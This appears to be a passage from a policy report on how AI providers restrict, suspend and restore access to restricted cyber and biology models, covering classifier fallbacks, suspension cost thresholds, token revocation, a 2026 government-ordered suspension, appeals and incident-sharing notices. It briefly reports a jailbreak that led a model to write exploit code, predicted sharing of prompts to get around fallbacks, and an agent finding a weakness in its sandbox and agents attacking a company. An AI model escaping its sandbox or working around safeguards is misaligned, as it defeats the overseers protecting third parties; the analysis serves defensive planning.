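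The 5% figure is Anthropic's own average, and the rate varied widely between users. Someone who writes marketing copy might never see a fallback, while a biologist would have met one constantly. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because the alternative was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months. By August it had retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

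An independent test gives some idea of how much performance users lose because of the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results on Agents' Last Exam, a set of tasks for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. When the safeguards diverted a task to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 used on its own. If the overall rate of 22.0% is a simple average, the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap of about five percentage points between diverted and undiverted tasks is only a rough measure of the loss.

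Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that developers who use the API now have to switch on fallback to a weaker model. Otherwise, they get a refusal with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The model Anthropic recommends depends on the category, and for some categories it recommends none, so the refusal stands. After a switch, the conversation normally stays on the weaker model for about an hour, even if the next question is harmless, and then the restriction ends automatically. To do this, Anthropic stores a hash of the conversation instead of its content.

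Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, to discourage people from probing the safeguards. It does so only in categories where it measures few false positives, which include biology but not cyber. This suggests that the cyber classifier still blocks a significant amount of legitimate work. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

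Users need to know when a switch happens. Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, on requests about developing advanced language models. After an outcry, it apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog. A hidden limit could be dangerous in security work, because if a tester unknowingly uses a weaker model and it finds no flaws, the client may conclude that its system is safe.

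A visible switch has a drawback too, because it shows attackers exactly which wording set off the classifier. Forrester predicted that security teams would soon be sharing prompts for getting around Fable's fallbacks. If they do, an overly cautious classifier encourages honest professionals to behave like attackers, and their workarounds could count as evidence against them.

### When a suspension is worth its cost

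A provider can use a simple rule to decide how sure it should be before it suspends a user. Let p be the probability that the user is misusing the model, C the harm that a wrong suspension would cause, and M the harm that a correct suspension would prevent.

If the provider suspends the user, it imposes the cost C whenever the user is honest, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If it does nothing, the harm M occurs whenever the user is malicious, and the expected loss is p × M. Suspending is better when:

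p × M > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

p > C / (C + M)

Suppose a wrong suspension costs a security firm $50,000 in lost work and a successful attack would cause $50 million of damage. The threshold for suspension is then a probability of 50,000 / 50,050,000, or about 0.1%, that the user is an attacker. The provider should suspend the user even if there is a 99.8% chance that they are honest.

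This result is not very reasonable, because C leaves out the cost of losing customers. In the earlier example of a restricted cyber model, where about 0.2% of alerts were correct, the rule would have the provider act on every alert. That would prevent nine attacks worth $450 million in total and impose $250 million of costs on about 5,000 honest sessions. The net benefit is positive, but few security firms would stay with a provider that treated them like this.

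The provider can do better with a cheaper response, such as pausing each flagged session for an hour while a reviewer looks at it. If each pause costs an honest user $500 and the pauses together prevent 80% of the harm, the total cost falls to $2.5 million, and the pauses still prevent $360 million of damage. The net benefit rises from $200 million to about $358 million, before paying the reviewers. With a low threshold, nearly everyone the provider acts against is innocent, so making each mistake much cheaper is worth some loss of protection.

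The same reasoning tells the provider when to go further. A broader response is worthwhile only if the extra harm it prevents justifies its extra cost:

p > ΔC / (ΔC + ΔR × M)

ΔC is the extra cost to an honest customer, and ΔR is the extra share of the harm that the broader response prevents. The table uses invented figures and keeps M at $50 million.

| Response | Cost if wrong | Share of harm prevented | Probability needed to prefer it to the response above |
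|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the session for an hour | $500 | 80% | 0.001% (compared with doing nothing) |
| Suspend the user for a week | $10,000 | 85% | 0.4% |
| Suspend the organisation for a week | $500,000 | 95% | 9% |

An alert with a 0.2% chance of being right therefore justifies only a pause. During the pause, the reviewer may find a signed permission, which would bring the probability close to zero, or a stranger's server among the targets, which could raise it well above 9%. A reversible step is valuable partly because it gives the provider time to gather this evidence. Suspending the organisation requires even stronger evidence than the formula implies, because honest colleagues lose access even when the alert is correct.

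### Why the numbers are uncertain

The rule depends heavily on M, which providers can rarely estimate. With C at $50,000, the threshold is about 1% if the attack would do $5 million of damage and 0.01% if it would do $500 million. To choose between these thresholds, the provider would need to know who the target is, whether the attack would work and how quickly the victim would notice. A safety signal that contains only a category and a severity doesn't include any of this information.

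M also includes only the harm that the suspension prevents. If the attacker can finish the work the same day with a freely downloadable model, suspending the account prevents little harm, however severe the attack. A provider that uses the attack's full damage as M will suspend too many people.

In biology, the possible harm is so large that any suspicion seems to justify action. Anthropic defended its broad biology block on similar grounds, saying that the risk of catastrophic misuse outweighed the frustration of legitimate users. That argument is reasonable for a fallback, which disrupts a user little, but applied to suspensions it would cut off vaccine researchers over the slightest anomaly. A more capable model also lowers the threshold for action, because a malicious user could do more damage with it. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin than its predecessor for this reason.

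C also varies. Losing a day is a nuisance for a firm doing a routine test, but if a hospital is using the model to fight off an intruder, losing access might cause as much harm as the misuse the provider fears. If C equals M, the threshold is 50%.

Since OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund, the customer bears most of the loss from a mistaken suspension. A provider that counted only its own losses might suspend small firms too readily and hesitate to suspend a large client whose contract it could lose. O'Brien and colleagues list damage to a company's reputation, revenue and legal position among the reasons it may fail to act, along with the fear that less careful competitors will gain. Fixing triggers in advance protects against both errors because the provider doesn't yet know which customers they will affect.

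### Automatic action and human decision

People may be too slow to stop an AI agent. The long-running model that OpenAI tested found a weakness in its sandbox in an hour. If a reviewer takes four hours to reach an alert, an agent like that will have finished before anyone decides whether to stop it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic action where a person would be too slow and the threshold is clear. For example, a filter should automatically block instructions for making a new pathogen, because the damage may be done once the text reaches the user. They compare this to nuclear reactors, which shut down automatically when sensors detect dangerous conditions.

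Automatic rules are also more consistent than human reviewers, who may hesitate to suspend a valuable account or to act on a Saturday night. But they apply errors just as consistently, so a badly set threshold could suspend hundreds of firms before anyone notices. An attacker with a stolen key could also exploit the rules by sending obviously malicious requests to get a company's security team locked out just before attacking the company.

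Human reviewers can read a contract, phone a client and recognise a situation that nobody planned for. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, for example, authorised employees review flagged content when the classifier's confidence is too low or the context is complex, according to the Frontier Model Forum. An experienced investigator may also choose to wait. O'Brien and colleagues point out that security teams sometimes avoid alerting an intruder so that they can learn who it is and what it wants. An automatic suspension removes that option, though waiting is hard to defend if someone is being attacked in the meantime.

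Under the cost rule, whether software or a person makes a decision should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Software can block a request, switch models or pause a session, because these steps do little harm and are easily reversed. A person should decide whether to suspend a user for a week or an organisation for any length of time, unless software has strong evidence of an attack in progress. OpenAI's documentation mentions human review and warnings for the suspension of a single user. It doesn't make clear whether the same applies to a whole organisation, where the case for review is stronger.

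This division works only if somebody answers the alerts. When reviewers have a backlog, an automatic pause with no time limit becomes a suspension, while one that expires before review lets an attacker wait it out. A provider could set the default by severity, so that a pause for a mild alert ends after an hour and one for a severe alert continues until a named person has reviewed it.

Companies also have to decide who may stop the system. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota, where any worker on the production line could halt it by pulling the Andon cord, as a model for shared authority, along with Amazon's practice of letting customer service staff withdraw a faulty product. They also describe how drug companies paused COVID-19 vaccine trials when a participant fell ill, and could restart them only after an independent board and the regulators had reviewed the case. Letting many people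 stop a system but requiring review before it restarts suits a model whose safeguards have failed, but is much less suitable for a wrongly suspended customer, because each extra approval prolongs the mistake.

### What stock-market trading halts can teach

After the crash of October 1987, US stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that automatically suspend trading when prices fall too far in a day. Under the version in force in March 2020, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halted it for another 15. A fall of 20% closed the market for the rest of the day. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days that month, and each time the market reopened on schedule.

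Traders knew in advance what would cause a halt, how long it would last and that it would apply to everybody. Customers of restricted models would benefit from the same certainty. The Comcast employees who asked for public misuse thresholds wanted something similar, and OpenAI's seven-day period already gives its customers a rough idea of how long they might be without a model. Suspensions could also be graduated, as they are on exchanges, which pause trading for minutes before they close for the day.

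Exchanges' thresholds are harder to copy because they are based on a public index, whereas a provider must use private records to estimate the probability that a user is malicious. If a provider published the exact score that leads to suspension, attackers could test their prompts and stay just below it. Known limits can cause trouble on exchanges too. China introduced a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 and dropped it the same week, after it had closed the market early on two of its first four days. Critics said the rule encouraged investors to sell before the limit halted trading. A provider can avoid most of these problems by publishing the kinds of conduct that lead to suspension, how far a suspension is likely to reach and how long it can last, while keeping the scores secret.

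Reopening after a set time also suits a trading halt better than a suspension over a stolen key. A short halt gives traders time to absorb news and find buyers, but a stolen key is just as dangerous after seven days as it was on the first. A provider can safely use a timer for a weak, unconfirmed alert, but after a confirmed theft it should restore access only when the customer has replaced the key.

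A market-wide halt also covers every US stock exchange at once, so a trader cannot keep selling the same shares on another. A user suspended by OpenAI, however, may be able to switch to another company's model the same day.

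## Carrying out a suspension while keeping essential work running

A provider can mark an account as suspended in a second, but the account's work takes longer to stop. Some requests are already running, and an agent may be halfway through changing a client's server. The provider has to stop this work quickly enough to prevent harm without causing an emergency for a customer that may be honest.

### What has to stop

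Suppose a provider suspends a security firm while the firm's agent is testing a hospital's network. The provider controls only some of what has to stop.

| What has to stop | Who can stop it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| New requests | Provider | Requests to servers that don't yet know about the suspension |
| Live sessions | Provider | An answer the model has already begun |
| Running agents | Provider and customer | Scripts the agent has already started |
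| Tool credentials | Customer or its client | Use of any login the agent saved or passed on |
| Access through a cloud company or reseller | The reseller, at the provider's request | Everything, until the reseller acts |

An agent needs the model to choose each step, so it normally stops soon after the provider refuses its requests. But a script the agent has already started, such as one that scans 5,000 machines, carries on without the model. The agent may also hold a login to the hospital's network. The provider didn't issue that login and can't cancel it, so it has to ask the firm or the hospital to do so.

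Agent software can also bypass a suspension by accident. Firms often set it to try another model when one returns an error, which is useful in an outage. But if the provider has suspended a firm because a thief is using the firm's key, the same setting may move the thief's attack to another company's model.

Resellers complicate suspension because they pass customers' requests to many companies' models through a single service, and the provider may see only the reseller's account. The provider must then either ask the reseller to cut off one customer or cut off the reseller and everyone it serves. A reseller may also have several routes to the same model. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* describes a suspension over a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic, in which the reseller closed its routes through both Anthropic and AWS Bedrock. If it had closed only one, its routing software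 might have sent requests through the other.

### Why access outlasts the decision

Software usually gains access to a service with an access token, a temporary pass from a login server. In one common design, the servers that run the model check only the token's digital signature and expiry time. They don't need to contact the login server for every request, but they also keep accepting an unexpired token after the login server has suspended its owner.

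A suspension also takes time to reach all of a provider's machines, which is called propagation delay. The longest period of continued access is roughly:

W = D + L + R

Suppose the propagation delay D is 5 minutes, the lifetime of a token L is 60 minutes and the longest time that a single request can run R is 10 minutes. A user who renews a token just before the suspension reaches the login server can keep sending requests for 65 minutes after the suspension is issued, and can receive the last answer after 75. An agent that sends a request every five seconds could make 780 requests in those 65 minutes.

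Cutting the token lifetime to 5 minutes reduces the total to 20 minutes. But 10,000 active sessions would then renew their tokens 120,000 times an hour instead of 10,000. If the login server failed, every honest user would lose access within 5 minutes.

Another solution is to send every server a list of cancelled tokens. This removes L from the formula and leaves 15 minutes, or 5 if the servers also cut off answers in progress. However, a server that cannot get the latest list has to refuse everyone or risk serving a suspended user. Refusing is usually the better choice for a restricted model, because it has few users and an attacker can do a lot in an hour.

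Withdrawing a whole model avoids the token problem. The servers simply refuse all requests for that model, whatever tokens people hold.

### When an agent stops midway

Suppose an honest hospital uses an agent to repair a flaw in its appointment system. The agent works in five steps:

1. Take the server out of service.
2. Copy the database.
3. Convert the database to the format that the repaired program needs.
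4. Install the repaired program.
5. Test the server and return it to service.

If the provider suspends access between steps 3 and 4, the hospital has a converted database that its old program cannot read. Nobody can book an appointment, and the explanation of what the agent was doing may be in a session that staff can no longer open.

The hospital can prepare for this by defining safe stopping points, where the system works even if the agent does nothing more. In this example they are before step 1 and after step 5. For a suspension between those points, the hospital needs a way to undo the changes without the model, such as an ordinary script that restores the copied database and restarts the old program. The agent's software should also save its plan and progress where staff can read them.

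These precautions require storage and time, and someone has to test the script. They also don't cover every action. A database can group several changes so that all or none take effect, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

A provider could let an agent continue to its next safe stopping point. That is reasonable when a customer's paperwork has lapsed, but during a suspected attack it gives the attacker more time, so the provider should stop the agent at once and leave the repair to the customer's script. Either way, the agent shouldn't decide how much time it needs, because an agent that has already exceeded its authorised scope might use the extra minutes to exceed it further.

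### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw a restricted model and its public counterpart from every customer because US officials ordered the suspension, not because a monitoring system triggered it.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times (2026) described the letter from a copy seen by Bloomberg. In it, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply.

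Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but he cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for using the second power, but it found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

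Lawyers also disputed whether the order concerned an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without receiving the model. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. The essay says officials would probably reply that a rival could copy a model's abilities by using its answers to train another model.

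### The reason behind the order

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the method gave attackers nothing new.

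Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives the administration's account that Amazon raised concerns about a jailbreak and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

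The dispute was hard to settle because the industry had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon method would score low on added ability. Such a score could help a government decide whether to demand a repair or a withdrawal, although the companies drafting the scale also sell the models.

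### How the models went offline

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

In Anthropic's products, new sessions moved to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8. Sessions already using Fable 5 ended with an error, and API requests to the model failed, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Developers whose programs specified Fable 5 therefore had to change them or wait.

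Cloud companies and resellers then had to act too. *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), a copy of the AWS notice on the outage tracker Pingoru, is timed at 01:26 UTC on 13 June, about four hours after Anthropic received the order. AWS wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Access may have ended before or after the notice was posted, so the gap only roughly indicates how long the models stayed available through Amazon. Vercel, a reseller, told its customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when the model would return.

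The order did not name Mythos Preview, the older restricted model, and Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that some of the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing could still use it. Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, confirmed that it still had access. But the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which had been invited to join the project, learned that it would not get access. Anthropic did not explain how it decided which organisations could use the model.

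### The order of restoration

Anthropic and the government negotiated daily, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, and access returned in stages.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees |
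| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own products, with the cloud platforms to follow |

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. It had a small number of known users, so officials could list the ones they trusted, which was impossible for a public model. Users on the list could still lose access, however, because Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time".

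Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the order to the end of the controls. Fable 5's users waited until the next day. Even if the model worked perfectly for the rest of the year, an 18-day outage would reduce its availability to:

(365 − 18) / 365 = 95.1%

Contracts for cloud services often promise 99.9% uptime, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. The June outage lasted almost 50 times as long.

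The losses from the suspension are harder to establish. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across both industries, and the UK's AI minister said that the pause had affected British customers, but neither estimated the losses. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which gave few businesses time to come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would probably do much more damage.

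### Why a narrow suspension needs personal data

Anthropic could have kept its American customers connected only if it had known who they were. The export rules count someone as foreign if they are neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, with a few exceptions. A French engineer with permanent residence in Texas could therefore have kept access, while a French colleague in the same office on a temporary visa would have lost it. Anthropic could not have told them apart by their internet addresses or credit cards.

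Anthropic would have needed the citizenship and residence status of every user, including people who never log in to its website. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that the controls could apply to foreign employees and contractors who use a model indirectly through an internal tool. A company with an in-house chatbot might have had to check the status of everyone who could use it.

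Privacy rules discourage collecting users' nationalities in advance. In May 2026 Anthropic had no obvious need for them, so asking would have been hard to justify under the GDPR's data minimisation principle. A database of nationalities would also be dangerous if someone stole it or a government demanded it. And it might not help with a later order, which could be based on employer or profession instead.

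Without the data, though, people whom the order does not cover lose access. An employer could reduce this conflict by certifying which of its staff may use the model, since it may already hold their immigration documents, but the provider would have to trust the employer. Or an outside verifier could check each person's documents and tell the provider only whether that person is permitted to use the model. Either system has to be working before an order arrives, because nobody can check millions of people in 90 minutes.

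The government's solution on 26 June was to exempt whole organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic could then go by a user's organisation, which it already knew, instead of their nationality. This is an advantage of trusted access. A provider that has vetted its customers can suspend or exempt them one at a time, while the provider of a public model may have to suspend everyone or no one.

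### Planning for the loss of a model

Customers need to decide in advance which work has to continue. An invented plan for a hospital's security team might look like this:

| Work | How long it can stop | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating an active break-in | Minutes | A second approved model, then staff with ordinary tools |
| Repairing a known flaw | A day | A weaker public model, with a person checking the result |
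| Routine penetration test | Weeks | Postpone it |

A second model helps most if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose the main model is available 95.1% of the time and the backup 99.5%. If their failures are unrelated, both are down about 0.02% of the time (0.049 × 0.005), or roughly two hours a year.

But a model and its backup may well be restricted at the same time. On the day the government partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor reported. A customer that had planned to replace Anthropic's newest model with OpenAI's newest would have found that one restricted too. An older model may be a better backup, since the June order did not restrict Anthropic's other models.

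The customer also has to test the backup, because instructions that work with one model may fail with another. The customer must pay for a second service, check how its provider handles data and run real jobs on it from time to time. For restricted work, the customer needs approval from a second trusted access programme in advance. The National Law Review also advised companies to check which models their software calls. A program set to use the latest model automatically could have switched to Fable 5 on Tuesday and stopped working on Friday.

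A team can also run a freely downloadable model on hardware it controls, where no provider can suspend it. The team then has to buy or rent the hardware, secure it, and probably accept a less capable model.

Defenders can also lose a model's help even when nobody has suspended their access. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's responders reportedly had difficulty using frontier models to deal with the incident. Responders often need to show a model an intruder's code and commands and ask what they do, and a classifier can mistake this for a request for help with an attack. A security team should therefore test its backup model on real attack material in advance. It should also apply for trusted access early, because it will have no time for vetting during a break-in.

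### What providers can do to limit the damage

A provider can offer a reduced mode instead of cutting a customer off completely. The customer might keep the ability to analyse logs and write repairs, but lose exploit development and tool use. The provider has to build and test this mode in advance, and an attacker might still get something useful from it. A reduced mode also doesn't help if the law forbids any access to the model. The provider can then offer only a different model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8.

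Advance notice gives customers time to finish jobs and switch to a backup. How much notice is safe depends on the reason for the suspension. A customer whose identity documents are about to expire could get 30 days. If the provider has found a weakness in its safeguards that nobody is yet exploiting, a few hours might be acceptable. Someone who appears to be attacking a stranger's server should get none, because an attacker would use the time to finish the attack.

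Some providers may want to exempt organisations that are defending essential services. Arranging exemptions after a suspension begins is too slow. In June the first listed organisations waited two weeks for permission to use Mythos 5, and a hospital with an intruder in its network could not wait that long. A provider could draw up the list beforehand. Where export controls apply, it would also need the government's agreement, since it cannot exempt anyone from the law.

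Exempt accounts are attractive to attackers, which is why the company in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario refused to keep its trusted customers connected. The provider can reduce the risk by limiting an exemption to named people with hardware keys, monitoring those people more closely and ending the exemption automatically after, say, 48 hours, though its staff then have to be available to renew it at night. Exemptions can also be unfair, because a large bank is more likely than a small clinic to know that it should ask for one.

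### Notice and appeal

Customers need to know what has happened in order to respond properly to a suspension. A useful notice states what the suspension covers, when it starts, the general reason for it, when it will next be reviewed, and what evidence could change the decision. The provider can still keep the score and the detection method secret.

Vague notices and misleading error messages can cause avoidable trouble during a suspension. Because Lutnick's letter did not describe the security concern, Anthropic first had to work out which jailbreak the government was worried about. On the evening of the order, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. LLM Gateway called its suspension of Fable 5 temporary, but its software returned error code 410, which under web standards means that something is gone, probably permanently. A program that followed the standard might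 have stopped checking for the model.

An appeal is only useful if the provider decides it quickly. If OpenAI took five days to review an appeal against one of its seven-day suspensions, a successful appeal would shorten the suspension by only two days. A provider could first review appeals from customers who show that essential work has stopped. It should also assign each appeal to someone who did not make the original decision, which is difficult for a small safety team on a weekend.

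Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains how organisations can apply for access to the company's current restricted model, but not how they can contest losing access. It is a product page, so the terms for doing so may be in customers' contracts.

Appealing to the provider doesn't help if a government has ordered the suspension. Anthropic could negotiate with officials, but its customers could not. On 23 June one customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to cancel the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. The company used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. A letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) had already questioned this use of export controls. The government lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit began, following talks with Anthropic. A continuity plan is therefore likely to help such customers sooner than a lawsuit would.

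### Appeals when the provider cannot see the content

If the customer holds the records, the provider may have suspended the customer knowing only the category and severity of the flagged activity. The provider then needs the customer's help to check its decision. But a penetration-testing firm may not want to hand over a conversation full of its client's secrets, and the provider needs to know that any records it receives are genuine.

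A provider could solve part of this problem with the hash functions that protect audit logs:

1. When the system stores a record, it adds a random number to each field, such as the target or the prompt, and computes a hash of the two together.
2. It combines these hashes into a single hash for the record and sends only that to the provider.
3. If the customer appeals, it reveals the relevant fields with their random numbers, and supplies only the hashes of the other fields.
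4. The provider recomputes the combined hash and compares it with the copy it received when the record was new.

If the two match, the customer has not changed the fields since the system stored them. The firm can then prove which address its agent tested without revealing what the agent found there. The random numbers prevent the provider from identifying a hidden address by hashing all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible ordinary internet addresses and checking which one matches.

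This method cannot show that the firm had permission to test the address, so the provider still has to confirm the authorised scope with the server's owner. A dishonest firm could also reveal a record of legitimate work and withhold one of an attack on a stranger. To prevent this, the provider should choose which records and fields it needs, starting with those that caused the alert.

The relevant prompt is sometimes confidential, for instance because it contains privileged legal material. An independent reviewer could then read it in the customer's systems and tell the provider only whether the work was authorised. This adds cost and delay, and both sides have to trust the reviewer.

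If nobody kept the content, an appeal has to rely on metadata, contracts and the customer's word. This can happen even with a restricted model, because Anthropic has allowed eligible members of its cyber programme who already had zero data retention to keep it for Mythos 5.2 until they can use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). If Anthropic wrongly suspended one of these firms, the firm's own audit log might be its only evidence. A provider also needs a default for cases that nobody can prove. It could restore access after a mild alert and require new verification after a severe one.

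### Returning access

Before restoring access, the provider has to make sure the cause of the suspension is gone. Replacing a stolen key may not be enough, because the customer's clients may also need to cancel logins that the thief found. If the authorised scope was out of date, the customer has to correct it. If the provider is still unsure, it can first restore low-risk functions or allow a limited number of requests, and restore tool use later.

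The repair may also change the model's behaviour. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Customers who had tested Fable 5 in June therefore needed to test it again in July.

After a suspension, someone has to compare an agent's saved plan with the current state of the server and, in most cases, start the task again instead of letting the agent resume where it stopped. During an 18-day outage, the hospital's staff would have repaired the appointment system themselves, and an agent that continued from step 4 could overwrite their work.

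When an appeal succeeds, the provider also has to correct the account's record. For example, a monitor might add up evidence into a score and raise an alert at 6.8, and an authorised test might bring an account to 7.0. Unless the provider removes the points from that test, the account will still be above the threshold when access returns, and the customer's next ordinary request could trigger another suspension.

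## Sharing incident information with other companies and governments

A suspension covers only the models of the provider that imposes it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google vet users separately, so someone who loses access to one company's restricted model may still have approval to use another's. If a security firm keeps a second approval as a backup, a dishonest tester at the firm could use it to continue an attack.

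There is little public evidence of how often suspended users switch AI providers, but banks have a similar problem with fraud. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, describes repeat offenders who move between institutions to avoid detection, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*.

If an attacker moves from one provider to another, an incident notice from the first could warn the second. The notice would not stop an attacker who switches to a freely downloadable model, but it could help the people under attack defend themselves.

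The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. In incident reporting, a company informs a regulator after an incident, within a fixed time. Incident response means containing the incident and recovering from it. A notice between companies is most useful if it arrives in time for the response, which may mean within hours.

### What a useful notice contains

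A provider that receives a notice has to decide whether the same attack could affect its own models and whether to act against anyone. The invented notice below contains enough information for the provider to start checking.

```
notice         118, version 1
sent           2026-11-12 16:40 UTC
sender         Provider A
what happened  An account used a cyber model to break into a server
               outside its authorised scope. Provider A suspended
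               the account at 14:20 UTC.
model          cyber-model 1.3, penetration-testing tier
indicators     target 198.51.100.7
               requests from 192.0.2.44
               hash of the exploit script: 5d0c...e91a
basis          Provider A's own log; the server's owner confirms
               that it gave no permission
confidence     break-in: high
               stolen key rather than dishonest user: low
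sharing        recipient's security staff only
expires        2026-11-19 16:40 UTC
corrections    Provider A's duty desk, answers within 4 hours
```

The indicators are technical traces that the recipient can search for in its own logs. The notice gives a separate confidence level for each claim, because Provider A can be sure that a break-in happened without knowing who was behind it. The "basis" line shows whether the sender saw the activity itself or heard about it from someone else.

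The notice expires after a week because attackers abandon internet addresses, and an innocent customer may be using 192.0.2.44 by then. Security teams often limit onward sharing with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). STIX, a common format for threat data, already has fields for confidence, expiry and withdrawal, so AI companies would not have to design a format from scratch.

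SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone*, a commentary on recent agent incidents, calls for much more detailed records of what the agent saw and did, and of how people and security systems responded. It also recommends saving outside material, such as a web page with hidden instructions for the agent, because the page may change or disappear before investigators look at it.

A detailed incident report would let another company test whether its own agents have the same weakness. But collecting the details takes time, and a sender that waits until it fully understands the cause will warn others too late. It can instead send a short report within hours and a fuller one after the investigation.

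### Separating the attack from the suspect

The sample notice names nobody, so the recipient can search for the target address and the script without learning whom Provider A suspects. The recipient can identify the user from its own records if it finds a match, and otherwise has no immediate need for the name.

Sharing names can also spread mistakes. If a thief used a stolen key, the name on the account is the victim's, and a notice with that name could lead to the victim losing access to every other model. Two people may also have the same name, so a notice could be taken to mean the wrong person.

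A name helps identify a suspended user who applies to another programme from a new address and with new tools. The first provider could then send identity details in a separate message, only to the company considering the application. Hashing an email address would not hide it from a recipient with a list of known addresses.

US law also treats the two kinds of information differently. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) requires a company to remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat before it shares an indicator. The recipient must protect the indicator from unauthorised access and obey any lawful limits the sender puts on its use. The Act does not forbid all sharing of names, since a suspect's identity may be directly related to the threat.

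### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main known channel between AI companies is a voluntary agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum. All of them had signed it by March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

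| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them | Possible attackers, methods of attack, technical indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, autonomous action |

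These categories fit attacks on models better than misuse by approved users. A new jailbreak belongs in the first category, and the use of a stolen key belongs in the second. But an approved tester who attacks a stranger's server may not have bypassed any safeguard or used the model without authorisation. Companies could probably share the case as information about a possible attacker, though the published definitions do not clearly cover it.

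The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, which covers about a year of work, reports that members have shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum says the exchange has improved members' safety measures.

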